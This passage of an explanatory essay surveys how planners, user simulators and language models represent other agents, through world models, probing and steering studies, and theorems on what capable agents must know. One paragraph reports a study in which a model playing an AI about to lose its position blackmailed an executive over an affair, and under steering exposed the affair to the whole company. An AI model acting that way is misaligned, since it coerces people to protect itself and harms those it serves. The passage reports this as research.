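Adding the planner also made the fights more sensible. GPT-5.5 rated 74.0% of the boss's actions as valid, compared with 63.6% when the same video generator ran the boss on its own, and it chose WorldMind in about 70% of comparisons. Gemini 3.1 Pro's choices were similar. Both judges are language models, so they may favour tactics chosen by another language model. The comparison also covered only one game.

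The boss has three of the five features: it has its own state, reacts to the player and deliberates. It has a fourth if its estimate of the distance, which can be wrong, counts as a belief.

Using a language model to control characters doesn't solve the memory problem. *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* (2026), a review, found that these characters eventually contradict themselves as their context fills up and summaries lose detail. It suggests that the main obstacle to believable characters may have shifted from dialogue to memory and a stable identity.

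### Practice worlds and playgrounds

Video world models can be used both to entertain people and to train agents. Google's *Project Genie* lets subscribers create and explore worlds for fun. Google DeepMind (2024) presented Genie 2 as a source of limitless new environments for training and testing agents, and later tested its general-purpose game-playing agent, SIMA, inside Genie 3. When an agent learns inside a generated video world, as Dreamer 4 did in its imagined Minecraft, any people in the video are imagined agents in much the same sense as Dreamer's monsters.

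Like those monsters, the human characters can respond to the agent's goal only through the agent's actions. TechRepublic's *Google's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training* quotes Google as saying that Genie 3 receives SIMA's actions but not its goal.

Runway let an agent control a robot in GWM Worlds 2 and told it to reach a red or a blue flag. The agent succeeded on its first attempt each time. This tested acting inside a generated world, and Runway doesn't describe the agent as comparing several imagined futures before it moved. In Google DeepMind's robotics demonstration, Gemini 4 Argon writes a plan and Genie 4 generates video from the steps, but the demonstration doesn't use Genie to choose between plans.

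Speed is one obstacle to doing so. If a planner generated 1,000 five-second futures one after another in real time, it would have to wait about 83 minutes before acting. Running many computers in parallel could shorten the wait, but a planner that needs only the probability that a pedestrian will yield can estimate it with far less computation.

### A human face on a thin model

A character can look completely human even when the system represents very little about them. The street sweeper has a face, a voice and a broom, but his directions come from a line of text and he may forget the conversation within a minute. Pluribus's poker opponents have no appearance, but they have four of the five features.

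WorldMind includes a small test of how much appearance contributes to a character's decisions. When Deng and colleagues gave the language model the current picture as well as the written information, the share of choices that followed the swapped descriptions rose by 0.5 percentage points in one game and fell by 6.5 and 8.2 points in the other two. Overall, the boss could plan its attacks at least as well without an image of itself or the player.

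Runway's design separates the two even more clearly. One developer could give the sweeper three stock replies, and another could connect him to a language model that keeps notes on what he believes, what he wants and who has treated him badly. If both versions produced the same line, the video model could generate the same sweeper.

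## Language-model agents that predict how users will react

A language model that can write dialogue for a fictional character can also write what a real user might say next. This helps assistants that handle complaints, edit documents or negotiate prices, because the best reply often depends on how the user will react.

Suppose a customer tells a shop's assistant that her new kettle leaks and that she has guests coming on Saturday. The assistant can anticipate her reaction in three ways:

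- *An implicit prediction.* The assistant writes its reply one word at a time and might apologise before asking for the order number. Its training may have favoured apologies because customers respond better to them, but its output contains no prediction about this customer. Any such prediction exists only in the network's internal activity.
- *A written remark.* Before replying, the assistant writes in its reasoning that "she will want the refund first". That sentence is then part of the text from which it generates the reply. *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (2025) trains agents to reason about the other person's mental state before they speak.
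- *A simulated user.* The assistant drafts a reply, and a separate call to a language model writes the customer's answer to it. The assistant can do this for several drafts before it sends one.

The remark describes the customer, while the simulated user speaks as her.

### Comparing replies before sending one

Planning with a simulated user takes four steps:

1. *Draft.* The assistant writes several candidate replies.
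2. *Simulate.* For each candidate, a language model plays the customer and writes her answer. The conversation can continue for a few more turns, with the assistant's side simulated too. Because the model's output varies, the program runs several continuations for each candidate.
3. *Score.* A further call rates how well each continuation turned out. In *How To Train Your World Model* (2026), the agent's own language model does this.
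4. *Choose.* The program averages the scores for each candidate, sends the best one and discards the continuations.

In the kettle example, the assistant might consider refunding the customer at once or asking whether she would prefer a replacement by Friday. Three continuations of each could look like this:

| Candidate reply | Simulated customer's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Refund at once | Thanks the shop and leaves | 1.0 |
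| Refund at once | Wanted a new kettle and now has to reorder | 0.3 |
| Refund at once | Complains that the kettle now costs more | 0.2 |
| Ask first | Chooses the refund | 0.9 |
| Ask first | Chooses the replacement | 0.9 |
| Ask first | Is tired of questions and leaves | 0.0 |

Refunding at once averages 0.5 and asking averages 0.6, so the assistant asks. But with only three continuations, a single one can change the decision. If the third customer who got a refund had also thanked the shop, refunding would have averaged 0.77 and the assistant would have chosen it.

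The choice also depends on the share *q* of simulated customers who leave when the assistant asks. Asking is worth 0.9 × (1 − *q*), which is more than 0.5 only when *q* is below about 44%.

Li and colleagues note that the computation needed grows quickly as an agent looks further ahead. Simulating three answers to each of three drafts produces nine conversations after one exchange. Repeating this for each conversation produces 81 after two exchanges and 729 after three.

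### From block puzzles to people

Early systems predicted how objects and software would behave. In *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023) used one language model both to propose the next step and to predict its result. Their method, Reasoning via Planning, searches possible sequences of steps with Monte Carlo tree search, as AlphaZero does. It solved an average of 64% of a set of block-stacking puzzles, while the usual method of writing out the reasoning in one go solved almost none.

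*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced WebDreamer, which applies the idea to websites, where an agent can't always undo a click. A language model describes how the page would change after each candidate action, then scores the result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or wrong (0). On one set of tasks, WebDreamer succeeded 23.6% of the time, compared with 17.6% for an agent that didn't look ahead. An agent that explored by clicking on the live sites reached 26.2% but took more than four times as long.

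Later work has extended these world models to more software. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) covers seven kinds of environment, including web search, Android phones and command-line terminals. But *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) found that world models add little when the agent already has a tutorial. It adapted WebDreamer to desktop programs and simulated each of three candidate actions three times.

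A user is harder to predict than a web page because much of what matters is in the user's mind. In *Social World Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a language model predicts the other person's next reaction and mental state, and the agent uses this prediction to revise its planned action. This improved results in difficult role-played conversations by up to 18%.

In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that faces the same choice as the assistant in the kettle example. It lists several weighted guesses about what the user wants. To evaluate a question, it picks a guess, simulates how a user who wanted that would answer, updates the weights and estimates how much better its next action would be. If users can correct mistakes afterwards, it simulates their corrections too, so it asks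 less when mistakes are easy to fix.

In simulated cooking tasks, users had unstated preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. The assistant satisfied 56% to 59% of these preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. Written reasoning was a poor substitute for simulating the user. In a separate question-answering test, GPT-5.4-mini rarely asked for clarification at higher levels of reasoning effort. It seemed to use the extra reasoning to improve its answer rather than to check what the user meant. Both tests used simulated users, so the results don't show how well the method works with people.

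### Practising on simulated users

An assistant can also learn from simulated users beforehand and then reply without simulating anyone. CollabLLM (Wu, Galley et al., 2025) does this to correct a bias in ordinary training. Such training mostly rewards a model for how good its next reply looks, so a clarifying question earns little reward because its benefit comes later.

During CollabLLM's training, GPT-4o-mini plays a user with a particular goal, which the assistant has to discover. After each possible reply, the assistant and the simulated user continue the conversation for up to a few turns. The reply's reward depends on how well the result meets the user's goal and how engaging the conversation was, with a penalty for length. Looking two turns ahead balanced quality and computation well.

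In one example, a user asks for code to split a text file into words. The original model immediately writes a program that also removes common words, which the user didn't want. CollabLLM first asks about the details. The faulty program scored higher on immediate helpfulness, but the questions scored much higher on the reward from simulated conversations. *Preference Tree Optimization* (2026) similarly produces training data by continuing each of several candidate replies with a simulated user.

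Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write documents with different assistants. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%. After training, whatever CollabLLM has learned from its imagined users influences its replies, acting as an implicit prediction of how real users will react.

### How closely simulated users match real ones

Simulated users tend to be too cooperative. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, asked 451 people to play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, then gave the same tasks to 31 simulators, using the same assistant throughout. As a customer, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people, and 1.0% of its turns were short, compared with 29.0% for people. When something went wrong, people were more likely to blame the assistant, while simulators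 more often suggested another approach.

This made the assistant's job easier. It succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. On an index that combines behaviour, success rates and customers' ratings, where 100 is a perfect match, the best simulator scored 76.0 and groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. The people were playing assigned roles, so customers with their own money at stake might differ from simulators even more.

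In the kettle example, a simulator might predict that 10% of customers will leave if the assistant asks a question, when the true figure is 50%. The assistant would then value asking at 0.81, but its true value is 0.45, which is less than the value of refunding at once. Telling a simulator to behave more like a person doesn't necessarily fix this. When Zhou and colleagues tried it on 50 tasks, some features became more realistic, but the overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

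Simulators also vary less in their behaviour than people do. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) took 5,000 real conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, and had 24 simulators pursue the same goals. They sorted the users' behaviour into 500 clusters and measured how much the clusters' frequencies differed, with 0 meaning no difference. Two samples of real users differed by 0.028 on coding, while the closest simulator differed from real users by 0.246. The gap was larger for writing, and most simulators behaved much like one another.

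A larger model isn't always a better simulator. In the same study, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama matched real users on coding more closely than a 70-billion-parameter version did. Accuracy also depends on who is being simulated. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulators with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and found that the simulators were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

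Training simulators on real users' messages seems to make them more useful for training assistants. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one assistant with different simulators and tested them with 283 people. When the simulator was a language model told to act as a user, people preferred the trained assistant to the original 51% of the time, which is no clear difference. With a simulator trained on real users' messages, this rose to 58%. CollabLLM did improve with a role-playing simulator, but the two studies used different models, rewards and tests, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

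None of this shows whether an agent can predict how a particular person will respond to a particular reply. In *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, Jiang and Wang (2026) checked every experiment in 25 papers on language models that predict or model other people. None compared a forecast with a real person's response to an action that the system or experimenter had chosen. Recorded conversations can mislead a model in the same way as recorded merges, because people often make concessions when they already expect a deal.

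### The hardest case for the thin view

A simulated customer has a claim to all five features of richness, unlike a simulated pedestrian or poker opponent. She has a history and a goal, reacts to the assistant, and can be wrong about the shop's refund policy. If the simulator writes private reasoning, as MIMESIS does, she can weigh one response against another. If she writes that she is upset about Saturday, the sentence stays in the conversation and can make her later replies colder. She can also describe her feelings, unlike a poker program, whose "regret" is a numerical total.

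The same network may produce both the customer and the assistant. In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' question-answering test, one language model plays the imagined user, writes the assistant's questions and answers, and scores the results. When they share a network, anyone who thinks the assistant might have experiences can't dismiss the imagined customer on the grounds that she runs on something simpler. As with GPT-4's written hypotheses about other players, an engineer can't list everything she contains.

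A defender of the thin view can point out that the planner needs only the scores. *Anticipating Social Consequences with Distributional World Models* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. Its model makes one forecast for each possible action, listing a few typical responses with their probabilities and likely results. For example, it might predict that a buyer has a 60% chance of accepting a price of $90 and a 90% chance of accepting $80. The lower price is better because it earns $72 on average instead of $54. In one set of role-plays, this method got better results than simulating 30 futures for each action, and used about a sixteenth as much text.

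But removing the short descriptions of responses while keeping the numbers made results worse in four of the five settings, so the agent choosing the action benefited from some information about what the other person might say. Language models also learn to predict human writing in general, so they may compute much more about the customer than the planner needs.

Another reply is that such a network produces fluent speech whatever else it computes. If asked for a complaint from a kettle, it can write a moving account of the kettle's shame at leaking, but few people would conclude that the network contains an ashamed kettle. The customer's "I'm upset" is similarly weak evidence, because the network would produce those words in that context whether or not anything inside it resembled being upset. The same words from a person are better evidence, because being upset is usually part of why a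 person says them.

The errors of simulated users fit this reply. If simulators reproduced the process that makes customers lose patience, simulated customers should lose patience about as often as real ones. *Mind or Message?* (2026) found a related gap in 160 simulated negotiations. The agents were better at predicting what their partners would say they believed than at identifying the hidden facts those beliefs were about. Their estimates of a partner's preferences also shifted with their own interests, even when nothing about the partner had changed.

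However, this shows only that simulated customers are poor copies of real ones. An unrealistically polite customer could still have experiences. Fluent speech is weak evidence of experience, but if the simulated customer wrote that she was only text and felt nothing, that would be equally weak evidence against it, since the network could have learned those words too. A transcript can't show whether she has experiences, so researchers have to examine the activity that produced it.

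## Looking for modelled agents inside networks

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer updates a long list of numbers for each word of a text or each square of a chessboard. When a language model writes an upset customer's lines, anything it represents about her is in these numbers, which researchers call the network's activity. Researchers can record all the numbers, but the numbers are unlabelled. There are four main methods for working out what they represent, and each can mislead.

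### Four ways to look inside

Probes, like those used to look for chess concepts in Maia-2, are the simplest method. To find out whether a network represents a customer's anger, a researcher could train a probe on the network's activity during conversations labelled "angry" or "calm", then test it on new conversations. A high score shows that the activity contains information about the customer's anger, but the network may never use that information. The anger may also be just as easy to detect from the text itself.

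A decoder turns a network's activity back into a picture. It can leave out something that the network represents, as probably happened with the ball in MuZero's Breakout. It can also add a ghost that the activity doesn't represent, if it has learned what mazes usually look like.

Causal swaps test whether the network uses the information. The researcher runs the network on two inputs that differ in some detail, then repeats the first run with part of the second run's activity copied into it. Suppose the marble is in a basket in the first story and in a box in the second. If copying a few numbers from the second run changes the answer from "basket" to "box", those numbers carried the marble's location. A swap that changes nothing is harder to interpret, because the network may hold the same information in several places.

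Steering adds a chosen pattern to the network's activity, such as the average difference between its activity on angry text and on other text. If the simulated customer becomes ruder, the pattern can influence what she says. But adding the pattern too strongly may put the network in a state it never reaches by itself, so steering can exaggerate the pattern's effect in normal use.

### What the wording gives away

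An assistant may adjust its replies to a user without writing anything about them. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for a hidden model of the user in Llama-2-Chat, an open language model. They couldn't find real conversations labelled with the users' details, so they had two language models write 13,900 conversations while playing users of a given age, gender, education or social class. After the user's last message they added an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", and trained probes on Llama's internal activity at the end of that sentence.

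The probes were right 94% to 98% of the time on new conversations. Accuracy generally rose in later layers, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that the probes weren't just picking up the raw text.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a simple classifier on the same conversations, using only counts of short strings of words and letters. It had no access to Llama-2-Chat's activity, but it did about as well:

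| Attribute | Always guessing the commonest group | Wording alone | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25% | 98% | 98% |
| Gender | 50% | 92% | 94% |
| Education | 33% | 97% | 96% |
| Social class | 33% | 96% | 97% |

Garg calls the score from wording alone the floor. The ceiling is the best score that anyone could get from the full input, and the headroom is the gap between them. A probe can show that the network has worked something out only by scoring within the headroom:

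share of headroom = (probe − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

For gender, the floor is 92%. The true ceiling is unknown, so Garg sets it at 100%, which leaves 8 points of headroom. The probe scores 2 points above the floor, a quarter of that headroom. For the other attributes, the headroom is only 2 to 4 points, and the education probe scores below the floor. All four probes score within the floor's margin of error.

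The floor is so high because the role-players had instructions to make the attribute show. Some clues also came from the style of the model that wrote the conversations. When Garg trained the classifier on one model's conversations and tested it on the other's, accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%.

A probe of a network that plays the board game Othello does much better by this measure. In Othello a move can flip the opponent's discs, and the network receives only the list of moves. A classifier that uses who placed each disc but ignores the flips gets 81% of squares right. A probe that labels each disc as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent gets 99%, which closes more than nine-tenths of the gap between the classifier and a perfect score. The network must therefore represent the effects of the flips.

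Garg's result doesn't show that Llama-2-Chat lacks a model of its user. If the text reveals the user attribute being probed, a probe can score 98% whether or not the network has such a model. Testing for one would require conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the attribute.

Steering provides separate evidence. Chen and colleagues pushed the activity towards one kind of user or its opposite and asked 30 questions for each attribute. GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to the intended users 93% to 100% of the time. For example, the assistant first offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after a push towards lower social class it claimed that there were no direct flights. Something in the activity can clearly change how the assistant treats people, but it could be either a representation of the user or a general association with cheap travel and tight budgets that would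 work the same way in a story about no particular person.

Results from real conversations are less impressive. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on conversations whose users had reported their own details. The probes beat guessing, but the best scored only about 70 at telling two equally common groups apart, where guessing scores about 50. The study also asked the models for advice after each conversation. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between groups, the largest gap between two groups averaged $342, while individual conversations could differ by up to $20,000. The topic of the conversation predicted the advice better than the user's details did. An assistant that seems to have formed a view of its user may therefore be responding mostly to the topic.

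### Four requirements

Suppose a simulated customer wrongly thinks that a shop gives no refunds after seven days, when the true limit is thirty. A researcher who claims to have found her belief inside the network should be able to show four things:

- *It beats the wording.* A probe detects the mistaken belief in conversations where a simple classifier of the text cannot.
- *It separates her belief from the truth.* The reading is "seven days", even though the network also has the shop's real policy.
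- *It changes her predicted behaviour.* If the researcher changes "seven" to "thirty" in the activity, she stops demanding an exception and asks for her refund.
- *It stays attached to her.* The change affects what she does throughout the conversation, and has no effect on what the assistant or another customer believes.

This standard is our own and, like the count of features, it is about modelling, not experience. A finding that fails it is poor evidence that a network contains even a detailed model of an agent.

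The user probes in Llama-2-Chat do no better than the wording alone, and they predict a fact about the user, so they don't test for beliefs. The steering results only partly meet the requirement about behaviour, because steering changed how the assistant treated the user, not a prediction of what the user would do.

### The opponent's reply in chess

A chess network is a natural place to look for an imagined opponent. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, a strong engine that usually combines a network with tree search. They used the network without the search, so any looking ahead had to happen inside the network. They collected 22,500 puzzles that it could solve and a much smaller network could not. In one, White sacrifices a knight on the square g6, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook gives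 checkmate on h4.

For each puzzle, the researchers changed one piece so that the winning move no longer worked. They then copied activity from the altered board into the original run, one square at a time. In layer 10, copying the activity for the square of White's follow-up move (h4 in the example) had an unusually large effect, typically equivalent to cutting the chance of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. The next most influential square, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

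The network also has a component that often carries information from the follow-up's square back to the first move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same type, had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. A probe correctly predicted where the follow-up move would land 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe of an untrained copy of the network.

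The evidence for the opponent's reply is much weaker. In 83% of the puzzles the reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece, so a swap on that square can't separate the two moves. In the other puzzles the reply's square didn't stand out. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies may have been too obvious, since they kept only puzzles where the small network gave the reply at least a 50% chance. The test may also measure the wrong effect. If the network lost the information about the pawn's capture on g6, the sacrifice would look no worse, so the chance of playing it need not fall.

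*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) sorted puzzles by which moves share a square and examined moves further ahead, up to the player's own fourth. Probes suggested that the network has information about the opponent's replies. But when no other move shared a reply's square, swapping the activity at that square never had a significant direct effect. In positions with two roughly equal first moves, disrupting the follow-up to one often made the network favour the other, so the network seems to consider more than one line of play.

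Researchers can also split activity into thousands of features, each active in only a few situations. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this for a newer Leela network in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. One feature responds to squares where the opponent's queen threatens immediate checkmate, though only about two thirds of its responses fit that description. Others track which squares the opponent's rook defends. In one position White could give checkmate at once, but the network gave that move a 29% chance and a different capture 36%. Lin and colleagues traced this to the network giving too much weight to defensive considerations around a single pawn. These features describe what the opponent's pieces can do, which doesn't depend on who is playing them.

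A network may also represent the right future without acting on it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, fed activity from the middle layers of Leela directly into the part that chooses a move. In 8,648 puzzles, the correct move ranked first at some middle layer but not at the end, usually because later layers shifted the choice to a quieter move. The signs of look-ahead that Jenner's team had found were still there. Steering the network away from safe play recovered the correct move in 71.7% of these puzzles. A probe that finds a prediction about another agent therefore can't show, on its own, that the prediction affects what the planner does.

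There is good evidence that Leela represents its own future moves and uses them, but much less evidence that it represents an opponent separately from the board. Both players see the whole board in chess, so these puzzles can't test whether a network distinguishes what an opponent believes from what is true. The studies also provide no evidence that the replies are specific to a particular opponent.

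Maia-3, the network that imitates human chess players, has a setting for the player's rating. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) removed each of the network's 128 attention heads in turn. These heads move information between squares. The test moves were forks, which here means moves that attack the king and queen at once. Raising the rating from 700 to 2500 moved the average location of the important heads 0.5 to 0.9 layers deeper in the eight-layer network, with nothing else about the network changed. Blunders showed a smaller shift in the same direction. A researcher who studies only one layer could therefore find much of the computation for one simulated player but miss more of it for another.

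### Tracking who knows what

Stories can separate belief from truth, as the one about Sally's marble does. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) uses simple stories in which two characters each fill a container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The question is what one of them believes a container holds. If Carla couldn't observe Bob, the correct answer for what she believes is in the bottle is "unknown".

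The researchers traced how the language model Llama-3-70B answers. It gives each character, container and drink a label for the order in which it appeared, so that Carla, the cup and coffee are all "second". It then uses these labels in two steps:

1. *Binding lookback.* While reading the story, the network stores the labels for Carla and the cup at the word "coffee", along with the drink's own label. When a question mentions Carla and the cup, it looks back for the place where both labels match and retrieves "second drink".
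2. *Answer lookback.* It then uses "second drink" to look back again and retrieve the word "coffee".

In one swap, the researchers took a second story, in which Carla comes first and pours tea, and copied activity from the end of its question into the original run. Copying it from after layer 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea", as expected if the activity already contained the word. Copying it from layers 34 to 52 changed the answer to "beer", which was the first drink in the original story but wasn't the answer to either question and didn't appear in the second story. This is hard to explain unless the activity copied from those layers represented "first drink" rather than "tea".

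A third step, the visibility lookback, handles sentences such as "Carla can observe Bob's actions". The network creates a label for that relationship and later uses it to retrieve information about Bob and add it to what Carla knows. To test this, Prakash and colleagues took a story in which one character can't observe the other and copied in activity from a story in which she can. The answer changed from "unknown" to the drink. Replacing the activity at the sentence about who can see whom was enough in layers 10 to 23, and replacing it at the question and answer was enough after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, the swap worked only if they replaced the activity in both places, which makes sense if the network was matching two copies of one label.

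Each experiment used 80 stories on which the network had answered correctly, so the results show how it succeeds but don't measure how often. Two other language models gave similar results, and the mechanism also appeared in tests on BigToM, an existing set of belief stories.

Lookbacks are the best evidence here for a modelled belief. A simple reading of the wording could hardly produce "beer", and changing the network's activity changes its answer about what a character believes. The evidence only partly meets the requirement to separate belief from truth, because the characters in these stories mostly don't know what is in a container, whereas Sally is wrong about where her marble is. Another limitation is that the swaps changed answers about beliefs, not predictions of what Carla would do next.

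The labels stay attached to Carla throughout the story, but any character who appeared second would get the same ones. The network's representation of her is closer to a row in a table than to a person's point of view, and nothing in the mechanism weighs options or makes an outcome good or bad for her.

### Emotions that move between speakers

A study of emotions comes closer to the fifth feature of richness, lasting states that are good or bad for the agent. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) examined Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic. They listed 171 words for emotions, from "happy" to "desperate", and had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character who feels each one. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activity over its stories, subtracted the average for all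 emotions, and removed patterns that also appear in neutral text. The result was an emotion vector, a direction in the activity that stands for that emotion.

The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user says that they feel great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. Raising the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, a dangerous amount, made the "terrified" vector more active in later layers. Similarly, "feeling" and "not feeling" an emotion both activated its vector in early layers, but the response to "not feeling" had almost disappeared by the later layers.

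These tests are strong evidence that the vectors track more than the wording. But the Tylenol example shows that a vector need not match the user's state of mind. The user is cheerful and unaware of any danger, while the "terrified" vector reflects the network's assessment of the situation. A researcher who took that vector as a reading of the user's feelings would get them wrong.

Steering clearly affected the model's preferences and behaviour. The model chose between pairs of 64 activities, and the researchers converted its choices into chess-style ratings. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity raised that activity's rating by an average of 212 points, which on that scale turns an even choice into a 77% preference. Adding "hostile" lowered it by an average of 303. In another test, an earlier version of the model played an AI that was about to lose its position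 and had learned of an executive's affair. Without steering, it blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Adding "desperate" made blackmail more common, and adding "calm" made it rarer. When steered strongly away from "calm", the model often told the whole company about the affair instead, and such extreme behaviour makes forceful steering hard to interpret.

The researchers then looked at whose emotions the vectors represent. They generated conversations between a human and an AI, gave each participant a random emotion, and extracted separate vectors for the speaker's emotion and the listener's. The two sets were nearly orthogonal, pointing in almost unrelated directions, so the network can represent an angry speaker and a calm listener at once. But the vector for an angry speaker was almost the same whether the human or the AI was speaking. Renaming the human and the AI "Person 1" and "Person 2"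 made little difference.

The vectors therefore work like the words "I" and "you", which refer to different people depending on who is speaking. When an assistant simulates the customer with the leaking kettle, it would probably represent her anger with the same pattern it uses for its own anger or that of any character in a story.

Sofroniew and colleagues also searched for an emotion signal that stays with one character throughout, even when the character hides the emotion or talks about something else. A probe trained to distinguish 15 emotions was right 76% of the time for hidden emotions and 39% for characters discussing a neutral topic, compared with about 7% for guessing. But it barely responded to ordinary documents, and the passages that activated it most had little to do with emotion. The researchers concluded that it had probably learned quirks of the training conversations.

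They did find that the network reactivates emotions when they are needed. If a text mentions a calm friend, the "calm" vector becomes active again when a later "her" refers to that friend. The network seems to retrieve her emotion from its stored activity for the earlier text, much as a lookback retrieves a drink. The researchers suggest that any lasting emotional state may exist only in this stored form, or in a more complicated pattern that their probes could not detect.

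The vectors themselves therefore don't meet the requirement to stay attached to one agent, and the network makes up for this by drawing on the earlier text. The simulated customer's disappointment about Saturday could affect everything she writes without being active between the times she writes. Whether that counts as a lasting state depends on whether a feeling has to continue while nothing refers to it. The study doesn't settle this, and it states that these "functional emotions" do not imply that the model feels anything.

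## Whether more capable models contain richer agents

Most imagined agents in current planners consist of little more than a speed, a range of poker hands or a label for who poured the coffee. But Yudkowsky's argument is about what planners will contain once they are extremely good at prediction. Several researchers have proved theorems about what any sufficiently capable agent must know, whatever its design. None of these theorems is specifically about imagined people, but they do set a minimum for what such a planner must know about the people it deals with.

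*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) traces this idea to the good regulator theorem, published in 1970 under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". The theorem proves less than its title suggests, because a rule that takes the same action in every situation can count as a "model".

### Reading a world model off an agent's choices

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a stronger result. If an agent is good enough at reaching goals, an observer can work out its world's transition probabilities, to within a known error, just from the agent's choices. The proof assumes that the world has a finite number of situations, fixed transition probabilities and a route from every situation to every other, and that the agent can observe everything. The agent accepts goals made up of steps, such as going to the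 kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, and the number of steps is the goal's depth. On every goal up to some depth, the agent's success rate must be at least a fixed share of the best possible rate.

In the proof, the agent faces a series of bets. Suppose the corridor robot can approach the same pedestrian repeatedly, and the pedestrian yields 80% of the time. The observer gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in two ways: over ten approaches, the pedestrian yields either at most *r* times or more than *r* times. The robot has to commit to one of these with its first action.

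| *r* | Chance of at most *r* | Chance of more than *r* | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12% | 88% | More than 6 |
| 7 | 32% | 68% | More than 7 |
| 8 | 62% | 38% | At most 8 |
| 9 | 89% | 11% | At most 9 |

A robot that always bets well switches sides at *r* = 8. The observer can calculate from this alone that the pedestrian yields between about 74% and 84% of the time. With 100 approaches, the robot switches at 80, which narrows the range to 79.4% to 80.4%. The robot may have no separate world model and may never calculate a probability, but it couldn't win these bets reliably without equivalent information.

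If the robot sometimes bets badly, the switching point is less informative. Let *P* be the true probability, *n* the depth of the goals, and *δ* the largest share of the best possible success rate that the robot misses. The error is then at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

For the pedestrian, with *δ* at 10%, this is 19 percentage points at depth 11 and 6 points at depth 101. In an experiment with 20 situations and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered models with low average error even from agents that failed some goals completely.

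An agent whose goals concern only the immediate result of its action doesn't need a world model. The corridor robot could learn that moving to the wall works better than walking straight ahead without learning that the probabilities are 95% and 80%. Capable agents can also know little about rare events. If a pedestrian does something once in a thousand approaches, the formula allows an error of almost half a percentage point at depth 101, nearly five times the true probability.

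The guarantee also covers only parts of a large world. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that an imperfect agent can't maintain a fixed standard on goals of unlimited depth. They therefore certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, and point out that agents often succeed with a completely wrong model of whatever is irrelevant to their tasks. For example, a shop's assistant could predict exactly how customers react to refunds but predict their reactions to jokes very badly.

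Richens and colleagues claim that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it. Their theorem therefore doesn't show that a capable agent runs rollouts or imagines any agents.

### What an agent must know about hidden states

Other people's minds are hidden, so a theorem about fully visible worlds doesn't directly apply to them. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that can't observe everything and that choose partly at random. These agents have to achieve more than half of the best possible success rate, because an agent could achieve half of it by tossing a coin for every bet, without revealing anything.

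The extended theorem holds even if every situation looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to what is really happening, and the agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes notes that if the goals refer only to what the agent can observe, the agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

Whether an agent needs to model a person's feelings depends on its goals. Suppose a care robot looks after a patient who hides his pain. If the robot has to do well at a wide range of goals about the pain itself, it needs information about how its actions affect the pain. If its goals are only about his complaints, a model of when he complains is enough. Designers usually have to set goals about behavior, such as ratings, purchases or replies, because they can't observe feelings directly.

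Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, studies agents that do well on average, without requiring a minimum standard on every goal. Each agent bets on whether some event will follow a given series of actions. Its regret is the share of the best possible success rate that it misses. If *w* is the probability that it bets the wrong way, and *m* is the distance between the event's true probability and 50%, then

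regret = *w* × 4*m* ÷ (1 + 2*m*)

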